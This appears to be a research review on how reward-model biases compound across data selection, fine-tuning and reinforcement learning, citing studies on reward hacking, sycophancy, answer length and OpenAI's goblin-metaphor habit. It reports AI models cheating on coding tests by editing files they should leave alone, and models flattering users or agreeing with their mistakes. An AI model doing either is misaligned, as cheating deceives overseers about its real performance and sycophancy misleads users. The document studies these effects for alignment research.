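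Cleaning the data requires an exact check, but only once and on a fixed set of answers, while the penalty requires a detector throughout training. In this experiment, the detector can be simple because every cheat changes a file that the model should have left alone. A developer whose reward model overrates flattery has neither an exact check nor a changed file to look for.

### A replication with more cheats

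In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used Countdown-Code to test their own training method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on o4-mini answers, 10% of which were cheats, then ran reinforcement learning with the flawed test. The model ended up cheating more than 96% of the time. That is about twice the rate Khalifa and colleagues found for the same model and share of cheats, so the percentages depend heavily on the details of training.

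A KL penalty did not help, as the rate stayed above 96% with coefficients of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. Damani and colleagues attribute this to cheats and honest answers having many tokens in common, but the penalty's small size is enough to explain it. If a policy goes from cheating 10% of the time to cheating every time and changes in no other way, its KL divergence from the original policy is $\log 10\approx2.3$ nats. At a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty is 0.023 points, while passing the test earns a full point. The reference policy had also learned from the cheats, so the penalty hardly discouraged them.

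The paper's own method adds a discriminator, a second model that learns to tell the policy's answers from the demonstrations. An answer earns a high reward only if it passes the test and looks like a demonstration. Cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to 1%, probably because frequent cheating made the policy's answers easy for the discriminator to recognize. True accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

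In the same experiment, Damani and colleagues also tested a condition missing from the original study, keeping the contaminated fine-tuning but using the exact check as the reward. The policy solved slightly more puzzles than with the discriminator. Correcting either the filter or the reward can therefore prevent the collapse. But they had no run with clean data, and Qwen2.5-3B can learn to cheat without demonstrations, so their experiment does not show how much the cheats in the data contributed.

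### Results with ordinary errors and with a model judge

The strongest contrary evidence comes from a preregistered experiment on small coding models. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the models on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises whose original tests accept some wrong programs. One group was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other for passing stronger tests, about 105 per exercise. After 400 training steps, the group trained with the original tests did only 0.20 percentage points worse on new exercises, and the data ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points.

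The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not rise much either. Programs that failed the stronger tests made up 14.5% of those rewarded in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake, and Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded these existing errors without introducing new ones.

This contradicts Countdown-Code less directly than it may seem, because Zhang's models had no contaminated fine-tuning stage and each wrong program passed only the tests for its own exercise. Li and colleagues suggest that the second difference explains the disagreement, though they have not tested this on real language models. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with other automated rewards, starting from a fine-tuned model, raised the proxy reward disproportionately on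 answers that an exact check rejected.

The closest case with a model as the scorer is *OPD Before RL* (2026), which trained models to answer science questions graded against a rubric. One version began with fine-tuning on answers a teacher model wrote to satisfy the rubric. The other began with on-policy distillation, which trains the model on its own answers with guidance from a teacher. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning with rubric scores as the reward.

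By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned version's answers for claims such as having met the requirements, compared with 1.7% of the other's. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims alone. The fine-tuned version's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the other's only from 0.894 to 0.889. The rubric had influenced both the demonstrations and the reward, much as the flawed test had in Countdown-Code. But the two versions also learned in different ways during the first stage, so the teacher's answers may not be the only cause.

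Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to exploit its reward. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes agents that did better on their training tasks but worse on new ones after reinforcement learning, which suggests that they were exploiting the reward. When the researchers changed only the starting model, using one fine-tuned on more diverse examples, performance on new tasks improved. They think that a model able to solve the training tasks is less likely to take shortcuts, which would also fit Qwen2.5-3B's lower cheating rate after fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions.

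### Filtering the policy's own answers

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, filtered a policy's own answers, whereas Countdown-Code used data written by a teacher. They also reversed the order of the stages, first training Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on prompts that leaked hints to the answer. They stopped before the policy came to rely almost completely on the hints, then sampled new answers, kept those that passed, and fine-tuned the policy on a subset. True accuracy counts only answers that do not depend on the hints.

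| Stage | True accuracy, mathematics | True accuracy, code |
|---|---|---|
| After early-stopped reinforcement learning | 30.5% | 19.6% |
| After fine-tuning on a random subset of passing answers | 32.0% | 15.9% |
| After fine-tuning on passing answers screened for cheating | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on prompts without hints | 48.4% | 36.5% |

Reusing the flawed scorer as a filter made the policy worse on code but slightly better on mathematics. Screening the answers helped in both cases. Wang and colleagues computed how training on each answer would change the model's weights, sorted the answers into two groups by these changes, and had a language model label the groups after reading 16 examples from each. The screen needed no exact check, but it recovered only part of the accuracy that clean prompts gave.

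Even perfect screening of final answers can fail to stop a model from learning to cheat. The post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an experiment where GPT-4o-mini solved programming problems that each included one incorrect test. The prompt encouraged it to pass every test, even by writing special cases. The researchers kept only honest solutions, checked them by hand, and fine-tuned the same model on them without the encouragement in the prompt. The model then cheated more often than it had before fine-tuning. When they kept the encouragement in the training prompts, cheating fell.

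Half of the reasoning traces before these honest solutions mentioned the tests, and about a third included a stated intention to pass them. The model apparently learned to think about passing tests even though every demonstration ended in an honest solution. GPT-4.1, which often cheated before training, cheated less after training on the same data, so the effect also depended on the model.

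## Style and agreement biases that grow under selection and training

Learned reward models tend to have mild preferences rather than a single loophole like the one in Countdown-Code's test. They may, for instance, score answers higher for agreeing with the user, being long or using a certain kind of metaphor. A single answer with such a feature rarely looks like a mistake, so the bias can grow for a long time before anyone notices. The most studied of these biases is *sycophancy*, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false.

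### Sycophancy after fine-tuning on selected answers

Africa and Mani, whose condition predicts when best-of-n makes a behaviour more common, also trained 108 models to misbehave and ran experiments on them. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and each had one of four faults, including reward hacking and sycophancy. To produce sycophancy, they fine-tuned models on conversations in which a user correctly states the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirms it. Many of these models then confirmed wrong answers too, on average 78% of the time.

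Next, they trained each faulty model with one of seven methods meant to make a model more consistent with itself. Most of these methods fine-tune the model on its own answers. Sycophancy fell in only 43 of 174 runs, while reward hacking fell in 111 of 175.

A further experiment used the public reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to select among the faulty model's answers for ordinary rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Reward hacking fell in 13 of 20 runs, by an average of 6.2 percentage points, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, which is very unlikely to be chance, but the average rise was only 1.5 points, and some of the other 18 runs may have shown no change.

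To find out how much of this came from selection, Africa and Mani added a control in which the model wrote one answer per prompt, always choosing the most likely next token, and was then trained on that answer regardless of its quality.

| Method | Source of the training answers | Average change in sycophancy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One unselected answer | −0.7 |
| Self-confidence | The answer the model finds most probable, out of three | +4.2 |
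| Diverse decoding | The answer a separate ranking model scores highest | −1.7 |
| Multi-view consistency | Answers that agree across different formats | +4.2 |
| Self-rewarding | One answer, with the model's own score written in front | +6.0 |
| Self-refinement | One draft, revised by the model | +7.8 |

The table only weakly supports Africa and Mani's conclusion that selection and scoring contribute to the growth of sycophancy. The two largest increases came from methods that generate one answer per prompt and select nothing, while diverse decoding, which picks the top-scoring answer, slightly reduced sycophancy. In direct comparisons with the control, only multi-view consistency differed significantly. Most of the other methods also sampled answers more randomly than the control, which could account for some of the difference.

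Their own diagnostic also provides evidence against selection as the main cause. In most of the conditions they checked, the rate of misbehaviour differed by less than 10 points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths of the answers. For models that hacked rewards, training on a single unselected answer reduced the hacking about as much as training on one chosen from 2 to 16 candidates. They attribute most of the changes they saw to the training answers as a whole differing from the model's usual output.

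A nearly flat curve can still explain a small effect. Best-of-4 moves the average answer from the 50th percentile of scores to the 80th. If sycophancy rises evenly by 9 points from the lowest scores to the highest, that shift adds 2.7 points. Such a slope could easily produce the 1.5-point rise under Skywork, but not the 28-point fall in reward hacking under diverse decoding.

Most of the measured growth came from one model, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which had no earlier instruction training. Across the five methods other than the control, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in this version and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned version. Since the average over all five models was about 4 points, the other three can have risen by only about 0.3 points each on average. Africa and Mani suggest that preference training had protected the instruction-tuned version, which would help developers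 who start selecting answers only after such training.

They also suggest why sycophancy should be harder to remove than reward hacking. Sycophantic answers tend to follow one template of validation and praise, while their models hacked rewards in many different ways. When 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter models answered the same prompts, the models' answers diverged about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. This fits the explanation that fine-tuning tends to keep what the training answers share.

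None of these experiments applied reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on selected answers. They measure the biases a model would have at the start of that second stage, but not how reinforcement learning would change them.

### One preference model, used in both ways

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured sycophancy under both uses of a single scorer. The scorer was the preference model, another name for a reward model, with which Anthropic trained its assistant Claude 2. They looked at three kinds of sycophancy:

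- **Feedback sycophancy:** the model praises a text more when the user claims to like it.
- **Answer sycophancy:** the model changes its answer to a factual question to fit the user's guess.
- **Mimicry sycophancy:** the model analyses a famous poem under the wrong poet's name because the user got the name wrong.

For best-of-$n$, they sampled up to 32 answers per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as $n$ grew. They also found that feedback and mimicry sycophancy rose while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning.

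Mimicry therefore moved in opposite directions under the same preference model. The starting models and training prompts also differed, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is worse than selection. Sharma and colleagues think the effects were mixed because agreement is only one of several things the preference model rewards. They also point out that a preference model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, and all three kinds were already present when reinforcement learning began.

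A scorer can be biased toward sycophancy even when best-of-n selection with it reduces sycophancy. In one experiment, researchers made a second scorer by inserting a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to it, before the conversation that the preference model rates. Selecting with this scorer gave less sycophantic answers than selecting with the unmodified preference model.

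In a harder test, they told the helpful-only model to agree convincingly with users who held misconceptions, then sampled 4,096 answers for each misconception. For about 25% of the hardest misconceptions, none of the samples was truthful, so even a scorer that always preferred the truth would have returned a sycophantic answer. The Claude 2 preference model returned one for about 75%. So for about half of these misconceptions, at least one sample was truthful, but the preference model scored a sycophantic one higher.

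Sharma and colleagues tested answer selection and reinforcement learning separately. They did not fine-tune a model on the selected answers and then apply reinforcement learning to it, so their results can't show whether the effects accumulate.

### Why the average can fall while some prompts get worse

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) found that the same reward model can favour agreement on some prompts and correction on others. They added a mistaken belief to factual questions, sometimes with a line such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

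They then applied best-of-n to a model that had only supervised training. Sycophancy rose with $n$ on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. Across all prompts, the corresponding model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the supervised one.

Whether the overall average rises or falls can depend on the starting policy. Suppose the policy agrees with a user's mistake with probability $p$, and every agreeing answer scores $\delta$ points more than every correcting one. Training of strength $\lambda$ under a KL penalty then changes the odds of agreement to

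$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\lambda\delta}.$$

The table uses invented numbers. Agreeing with a mistake scores one point more than correcting it on 35% of prompts and one point less on the other 65%. One policy starts out agreeing with 10% of mistakes on every kind of prompt, and the other starts at 50%.

| Total strength | Average agreement, starting at 10% | Average agreement, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
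| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 11% | 43% |
| 2 | 17% | 39% |
| 4 | 30% | 36% |

With the same scorer and prompts, one policy becomes more sycophantic and the other less. A policy that rarely agrees has little to gain on prompts where the scorer favours correction, so its average changes mainly because of the other prompts. Both policies approach 35% because, with enough optimization, they agree wherever agreement scores higher. This could be one reason Sharma and colleagues saw mimicry fall from one starting model and rise from another, although they didn't test it.

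The first column also shows that a second stage can expose a bias that was barely visible after the first. Selection and fine-tuning at strength 1 raise average agreement by less than one point, so a developer who checked it at that stage would probably see nothing wrong. Reinforcement learning at strength 1 with the same scorer then adds 6 points. In the second column, average agreement falls in both stages, but on the 35% of prompts where the scorer favours agreement, the policy's agreement rate rises from 50% to 88%.

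A scorer can't amplify a policy's agreement with a certain mistake if the policy never agrees with it. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, the change in agreement is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy agrees, so the change is zero when the policy always or never agrees. Training data can therefore matter even when it barely changes average agreement, because it can introduce agreement on prompts where the policy had none.

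### How agreement enters the score

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward model's preference for agreement to the annotators. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the annotators' choices exactly, the average score gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that annotators choose the agreeing one. Log-odds give extra weight to lopsided choices. Suppose that annotators prefer the agreeing answer 57% of the time on nine pairs in ten, and prefer the correction 95% of the time on the tenth. They choose the agreeing answer 51.8% of the time overall, but the reward model scores agreeing answers 0.04 points lower on average.

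How often people prefer agreement is therefore only a rough guide to what a reward model will learn, but the counts are still useful. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a judge model to rate how far each answer in three public datasets of human preferences went along with the user. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three.

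Much of this preference was reasonable because the user was often right. The datasets diverged most when the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Two reward models, each trained on one of these datasets, could therefore score flattery differently, even though both learned from human choices.

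Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested biased scorers in reinforcement learning. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make a judge model favour sycophantic answers. For each value, another model wrote one grading rubric that emphasized it and one that emphasized its opposite. The instructions for writing the rubrics didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each rubric and measured how often it agreed with users when it shouldn't.

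| Training steps | Gap in inappropriate agreement between the paired rubrics (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 250 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 |

The gap was still growing when training stopped, by which point all 20 values showed it. The effect was modest. Models trained on emphasized values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 37.9% for a neutral rubric. The researchers had chosen the values to produce this result, and 20 values picked at random shifted agreement in both directions. The experiment had no selection stage, but it shows the slow, steady growth to expect from a mild bias when the scorer stays fixed.

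### Sycophancy that is there before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, challenge the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy. They studied three model families (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) whose developers had published a checkpoint after each training stage. They tested whether each checkpoint abandons a correct answer under pressure, echoes the user's opinions, or validates the user too readily when giving personal advice.

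Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. The average rise across all nine was only about 0.3 points. By contrast, models scored 27 to 35 points higher for validating advice after supervised fine-tuning than the base models did, but they were less sycophantic on the pressure test.

This is good evidence against blaming preference training alone, but reward models could still have contributed. Much of the fine-tuning data in these recipes came from larger models that had already been through preference training. If a reward model had made those larger models flattering, the new model would learn flattery from their answers during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training of its own. Yang and colleagues raise this possibility but can't rule it out, because the developers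 of those larger models haven't published their recipes.

They also looked for sycophancy in the training data, using a direction in each model's activations. Adding this direction to the activations makes the model more sycophantic, and subtracting it makes the model less so. In the preference data of all three families, the preferred answers lay further along this direction than the rejected ones, so preference training favoured sycophancy to some extent. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were all fine-tuning datasets.

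All three families used DPO or a close relative for preference training, so the study doesn't test reinforcement learning with a reward model. OLMo 3 later went through reinforcement learning, but its rewards came from automatic checks. Its score for echoing opinions rose by 11.7 points in that stage, more than in any of the nine preference-training comparisons. Automatic checks don't reward flattery, and the researchers don't explain the rise.

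### Answers that get longer each round

Length is easier to measure than sycophancy, and *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) provides one of the clearest records of answers getting longer. The researchers started from Llama 2 70B. In each round, the current model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each of them out of 5. The researchers then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one and trained the next model on these pairs with DPO.

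| Model | Average answer length | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement of the model's judgments with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-rewarding | 1,092 | 9.9% | 78.7% |
| After one round | 1,552 | 15.4% | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 2,552 | 20.4% | 81.7% |

The answers more than doubled in length, though the paper doesn't give the unit. The judging instructions probably encouraged this, since they reserved the top two scores for answers that were comprehensive or showed expert knowledge, and mentioned conciseness only once. The model's agreement with human rankings rose at the same time, so a scorer can become more accurate on a fixed test while the policy it trains keeps drifting. The test used human-written answers, so it couldn't measure how well the model judged its own increasingly long ones.

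The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that answer length may have influenced them. The evaluation didn't control for length, so it can't show how much of the gain would remain among answers of equal length. In a small blind comparison, the researchers also preferred the later models. But scores on some tests with fixed answers fell over the two rounds, from 57.5 to 53.1 on difficult science questions and from 35.5 to 31.9 on factual ones. Forgetting could explain these losses without any effect of length.

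Length grew more in the second round (1,000) than in the first (460). If the policy exactly imitated best-of-n with a fixed scorer, each increase would be smaller than the last. Several differences could explain the faster growth. DPO also pushes the policy away from the losing answers, the second round used 6,942 pairs instead of 3,964, and the judge changed along with the policy. Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuning on good answers alone didn't help their model, so these figures don't show how fast length would grow under rejection sampling. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, repeated fine-tuning on the winners left length almost unchanged.

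When the policy is its own judge, chance can determine even the direction of the drift. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 during reinforcement learning, without any criteria. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, and the only planned difference was that two groups of runs used different ways of asking for the rating. Yet each run ended with a different style. Some models claimed to have feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls this a toy project and didn't test which parts of the design mattered. A plausible explanation is that early random differences changed the judge as well as the policy, and the changed judge then rewarded more of the same. A fixed reward model can't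 drift this way, so different runs against it should at least share the same biases.

### Creature metaphors in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traces one such bias through several generations of a deployed system. It explains why the company's GPT-5 models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming, but the one with GPT-5.4 was bigger, and OpenAI investigated further.

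The habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to use playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. This is a common kind of systematic error. The developers wanted playfulness, and because creature metaphors are playful, the reward scored them higher than the developers intended.

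The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. Shared weights are a likely reason, as they are when cheats spread from one puzzle to another.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through training data, in which answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning go into later supervised fine-tuning and strengthen the habit further. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin", and further investigation found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality.

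OpenAI doesn't say how it chose the answers in the fine-tuning data, including whether it used the Nerdy reward. The choice of method affects how fast the habit could grow. Suppose reinforcement learning has raised the share of answers with creature metaphors to 2%. If OpenAI picked answers by a standard unrelated to style, such as correctness, about 2% of the fine-tuning examples would contain them. If it picked the best of four answers with a reward that always ranked those with creature metaphors first, the share would be 7.8%. The habit could reach the next model in either case, because the policy that generated the data already had it.

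The case is therefore clear evidence that a reward's bias can pass into later training data, but it doesn't show that one scorer both curated the data and optimized the policy, or how much the data contributed. GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so its own reinforcement learning may also have included the faulty reward. Separating the data's effect from the reward's would require training the same model without the creature examples, as Khalifa and colleagues did with the cheats in Countdown-Code, and OpenAI reports no such run.

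OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the instruction forbids the model to mention such creatures unless they are clearly relevant to the user's query. A word filter works here because the habit involves a short list of words. Sycophantic answers share no such list, so filtering them would require another judge model, which may itself favour agreement.

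## Retraining the reward model between rounds

A bias keeps growing only as long as the scorer rewards it, so the main reply to the worry about compounding is that developers don't have to reuse the same scorer unchanged. After each round of training, they can ask people to compare the current policy's answers, then train a new reward model on those comparisons for the next round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set this out as a loop. Starting from a fine-tuned policy $\pi_0$, round $k$ has four steps:

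1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the latest policy, $\pi_{k-1}$.
2. Have annotators mark the better answer in each pair.
3. Train a new reward model $R_k$ on the comparisons.
4. Choose a starting policy and train it against $R_k$ with reinforcement learning. The result is $\pi_k$.

A pipeline with rejection sampling also uses $R_k$ to choose which answers to fine-tune on before step 4. The loop does not specify whether $R_k$ is trained on all the comparisons so far or only the newest, or whether step 4 starts from $\pi_0$ or $\pi_{k-1}$.

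### What new labels can correct

Suppose the annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula but judge answers by $v+a$, where $v$ is the true reward and $a$ is a bias they share, such as a liking for flattery. The reward model's error then has two parts:

$$r-v=(r-v-a)+a.$$

The term in brackets is the reward model's error in predicting the annotators' preferences. New comparisons reduce this error for answers similar to those compared. More comparisons from the same annotators don't change the bias $a$.

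A reward model can become poor at predicting which answers annotators prefer within weeks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Roughly every month, Meta added a batch of human comparisons and retrained its reward model on all the data so far. The table gives each version's accuracy on comparisons of answers within fixed conversations.

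| Trained on data through | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy on comparisons from live chats with annotators fell from 60.8% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Retraining restored accuracy on each new batch and barely reduced it on old ones. The product and its users' requests were also changing, so changes in the policy probably explain only part of the drop.

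*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reward model too simple to represent people's preferences exactly will fit them best on the answers in its training data. So even unlimited comparisons of an old policy's answers may not lead to the best policy.

For example, suppose the level of detail $b$ contributes $b-b^2/4$ to the true reward, so extra detail helps up to $b=2$ and hurts after that. The reward model can only fit a straight line. If $b$ is normally distributed around an average of $\mu$, the best line has slope $1-\mu/2$. The original answers average $b=0$, so the slope is 1 and the reward model always favours more detail. Once training has pushed the average to 4, the true reward is back where it started. Training further against the same reward model until the average reaches 6 would leave the true reward 3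 points lower. Retraining the reward model on comparisons of the current answers changes the slope to $-1$, so the same amount of further training instead lowers the average to 2, where the true reward is highest.

New comparisons are less useful for correcting the reward model once most of the policy's answers contain an exploit. If 95% contain it, both answers in a pair usually do, and the annotator's choice then provides no information about it. Only 95 pairs in 1,000 will include one answer with the exploit and one without, and at 99.9% only two will. Developers can avoid this by collecting labels early or by pairing answers from different models. Meta's team drew some of its alternative answers from a pool of policies.

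### Errors that the labellers share

If annotators choose the more flattering of two otherwise equal answers 57% of the time, a perfectly fitted reward model gives flattery 0.28 extra points. Collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that bonus more precise. The retrained reward model converges to the annotators' tastes, much as repeated filtering with a fixed verifier converges to the answer built into that verifier.

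Nie and colleagues found biases of this kind in user feedback. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common, so a model trained to predict the thumbs-up learned to favour flattery. They also tended to skip the thumbs-up when the character asked a clarifying question, which taught the model to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. Collecting millions more conversations would not remove these biases, because users would have the same habits.

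Changing what annotators look for can help with problems that more labels can't fix. When one version of Meta's model began to overuse emojis, the team revised its annotation guidelines and its mix of training data, and emoji use fell in later versions.

Experiments with a gold reward model leave out this problem because the gold model both labels the comparisons and scores the final policy, so its labels are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own experiments.

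### Four rounds with small models

Wolf and colleagues tested the loop with such a gold model, which had 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million. In each of four rounds, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset. The policy then trained for 6,000 steps of PPO, and the researchers scored its answers to 2,000 new instructions. They ran nearly every configuration with eight random seeds, and one with four.

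The KL penalty coefficient was only 0.0001, so a policy 200 nats from its starting point lost just 0.02 points of reward. The penalty therefore did little to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed to below zero once the policy's KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original fine-tuned model kept a positive gold score even at that distance. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained in every configuration. At large KL divergences, the distributions of proxy and gold scores still drifted apart, more than their averages showed.

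Training each new reward model on all the comparisons so far worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using only the newest 1,000, or a sample of 1,000 from all rounds, gave lower gold scores. Part of the advantage came from having more data, since the pooled set had grown to 4,000 comparisons by the last round. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat guessing, so the first round may have been unusually easy to improve on. But the runs limited to 1,000 comparisons per round also did much better than the first round, so the source of the comparisons mattered as well as their number.

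Combining old and new reward models was less useful. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or their weights did about as well as using the newest one alone. With the larger models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the data.

These results support the Llama 2 team's guess that its repeated updates had helped to prevent a divergence between its own reward models and a more general one. They don't show that the loop must eventually settle. Wolf and colleagues describe the ideal end point as a reward model with parameters $\phi^*$ satisfying

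$$\phi^*=\arg\min_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D(\phi^*)}\big[\ell(x,y;\phi)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss and $\mathcal D(\phi^*)$ is the distribution of answers from a policy optimized against that reward model. Retraining on those answers would then change nothing. A known theorem guarantees steady convergence to such a point if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the answers. PPO generally breaks that condition, because a slightly different reward can lead to a very different policy.

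### Restarting or continuing the policy

The most important result came from comparing starting policies. Wolf and colleagues tested three options, one of which starts each round with weights partway between the previous round's initial and final weights.

| Start of each round | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| Original fine-tuned model | Most robust, with the least overoptimization |
| Partway between the last round's initial and final weights | Improved on average, but did not rescue badly overoptimized runs |
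| Latest policy | Overoptimized again in round two, with an average gold score no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

Policies that continued training from an overoptimized checkpoint failed even though each round used a reward model trained on newer comparisons. Restarting with the same sampling method for comparisons gave better results every round, so the sampling method alone can't explain the failure.

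The theory of added strengths explains part of this. A policy that continues training from the first round keeps the first reward model's error at full strength, and the new reward model has to outweigh it. A restarted policy loses that error, along with whatever real improvement the first round made. The information gained from the first round remains, because the new reward model still trains on comparisons of the old policy's answers.

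In this ideal case, a good enough reward model can always repair a continuing policy, because reweighting never reduces an answer's probability to zero. In practice, reinforcement learning can reinforce only the answers the policy writes, and a badly overoptimized policy may almost never write a normal one. Wolf and colleagues likewise attribute the failure to the policy's answers becoming less varied after prolonged optimization.

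Their result counts against Gao and colleagues' prediction that each newly trained reward model lets the policy keep improving. That prediction assumed that each run continues from the last and the curves keep the same shape. The test was harsh, though, because the policies had gone well past their peaks before the next round began.

Restarting from the original policy each round also limits the errors that new labels can't fix. Suppose 20% of the original policy's answers flatter the user, and the annotators' bias adds 0.28 points to the scores of flattering answers in every round. After five rounds of optimization at strength 2, about 81% of answers are flattering if each round continues from the previous policy, because the strengths add up to 10. If each round restarts, about 31% are flattering after the last round.

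### When continuing works

A policy can continue training safely if the reward model is updated as the policy changes. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model at Google DeepMind, using a larger reward model to simulate human choices. One method restarted both the policy and the reward model every 25,600 choices and trained them on all the data so far, which beat training once on choices between the original policy's answers. Another method, which updated both models after every 64 choices without restarting the policy, did better still.

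Earlier methods of continuous updating eventually collapsed after multiple batches. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal. If the first of two answers has a 70% predicted chance of winning, the signals are $+0.2$ and $-0.2$. A constant of 0.05 changes these to $+0.25$ and $-0.15$, so training raises the first answer's probability more than it lowers the second's. This probably helps because pushing answers down can move probability to text that nobody has rated. The same simulator supplied the labels and judged the results, so this experiment also leaves out errors that labellers share.

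Wolf and colleagues let the policy train for thousands of steps against a fixed reward model, while Asghari and colleagues let it change only slightly between updates. That difference may explain why continuing failed in one experiment and succeeded in the other, although the models and training methods also differed.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a compromise for long runs of reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. When performance suddenly dropped or the KL divergence spiked, the researchers kept the current policy, made it the new reference policy, and reset the optimizer, which restored stable training. With a flawed reward model, however, the new reference would include everything the policy had already learned from the reward model's errors.

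Restarting also carries a risk, because a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for training another. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, trained simulated robots on learned rewards, then froze those rewards and used them to train new policies from scratch. When the original policy trained longer between rounds of labelling, it performed better, but the new policies performed worse. The comparisons then covered mostly good behaviour, so the reward model had learned little about the poor behaviour a new policy starts with.

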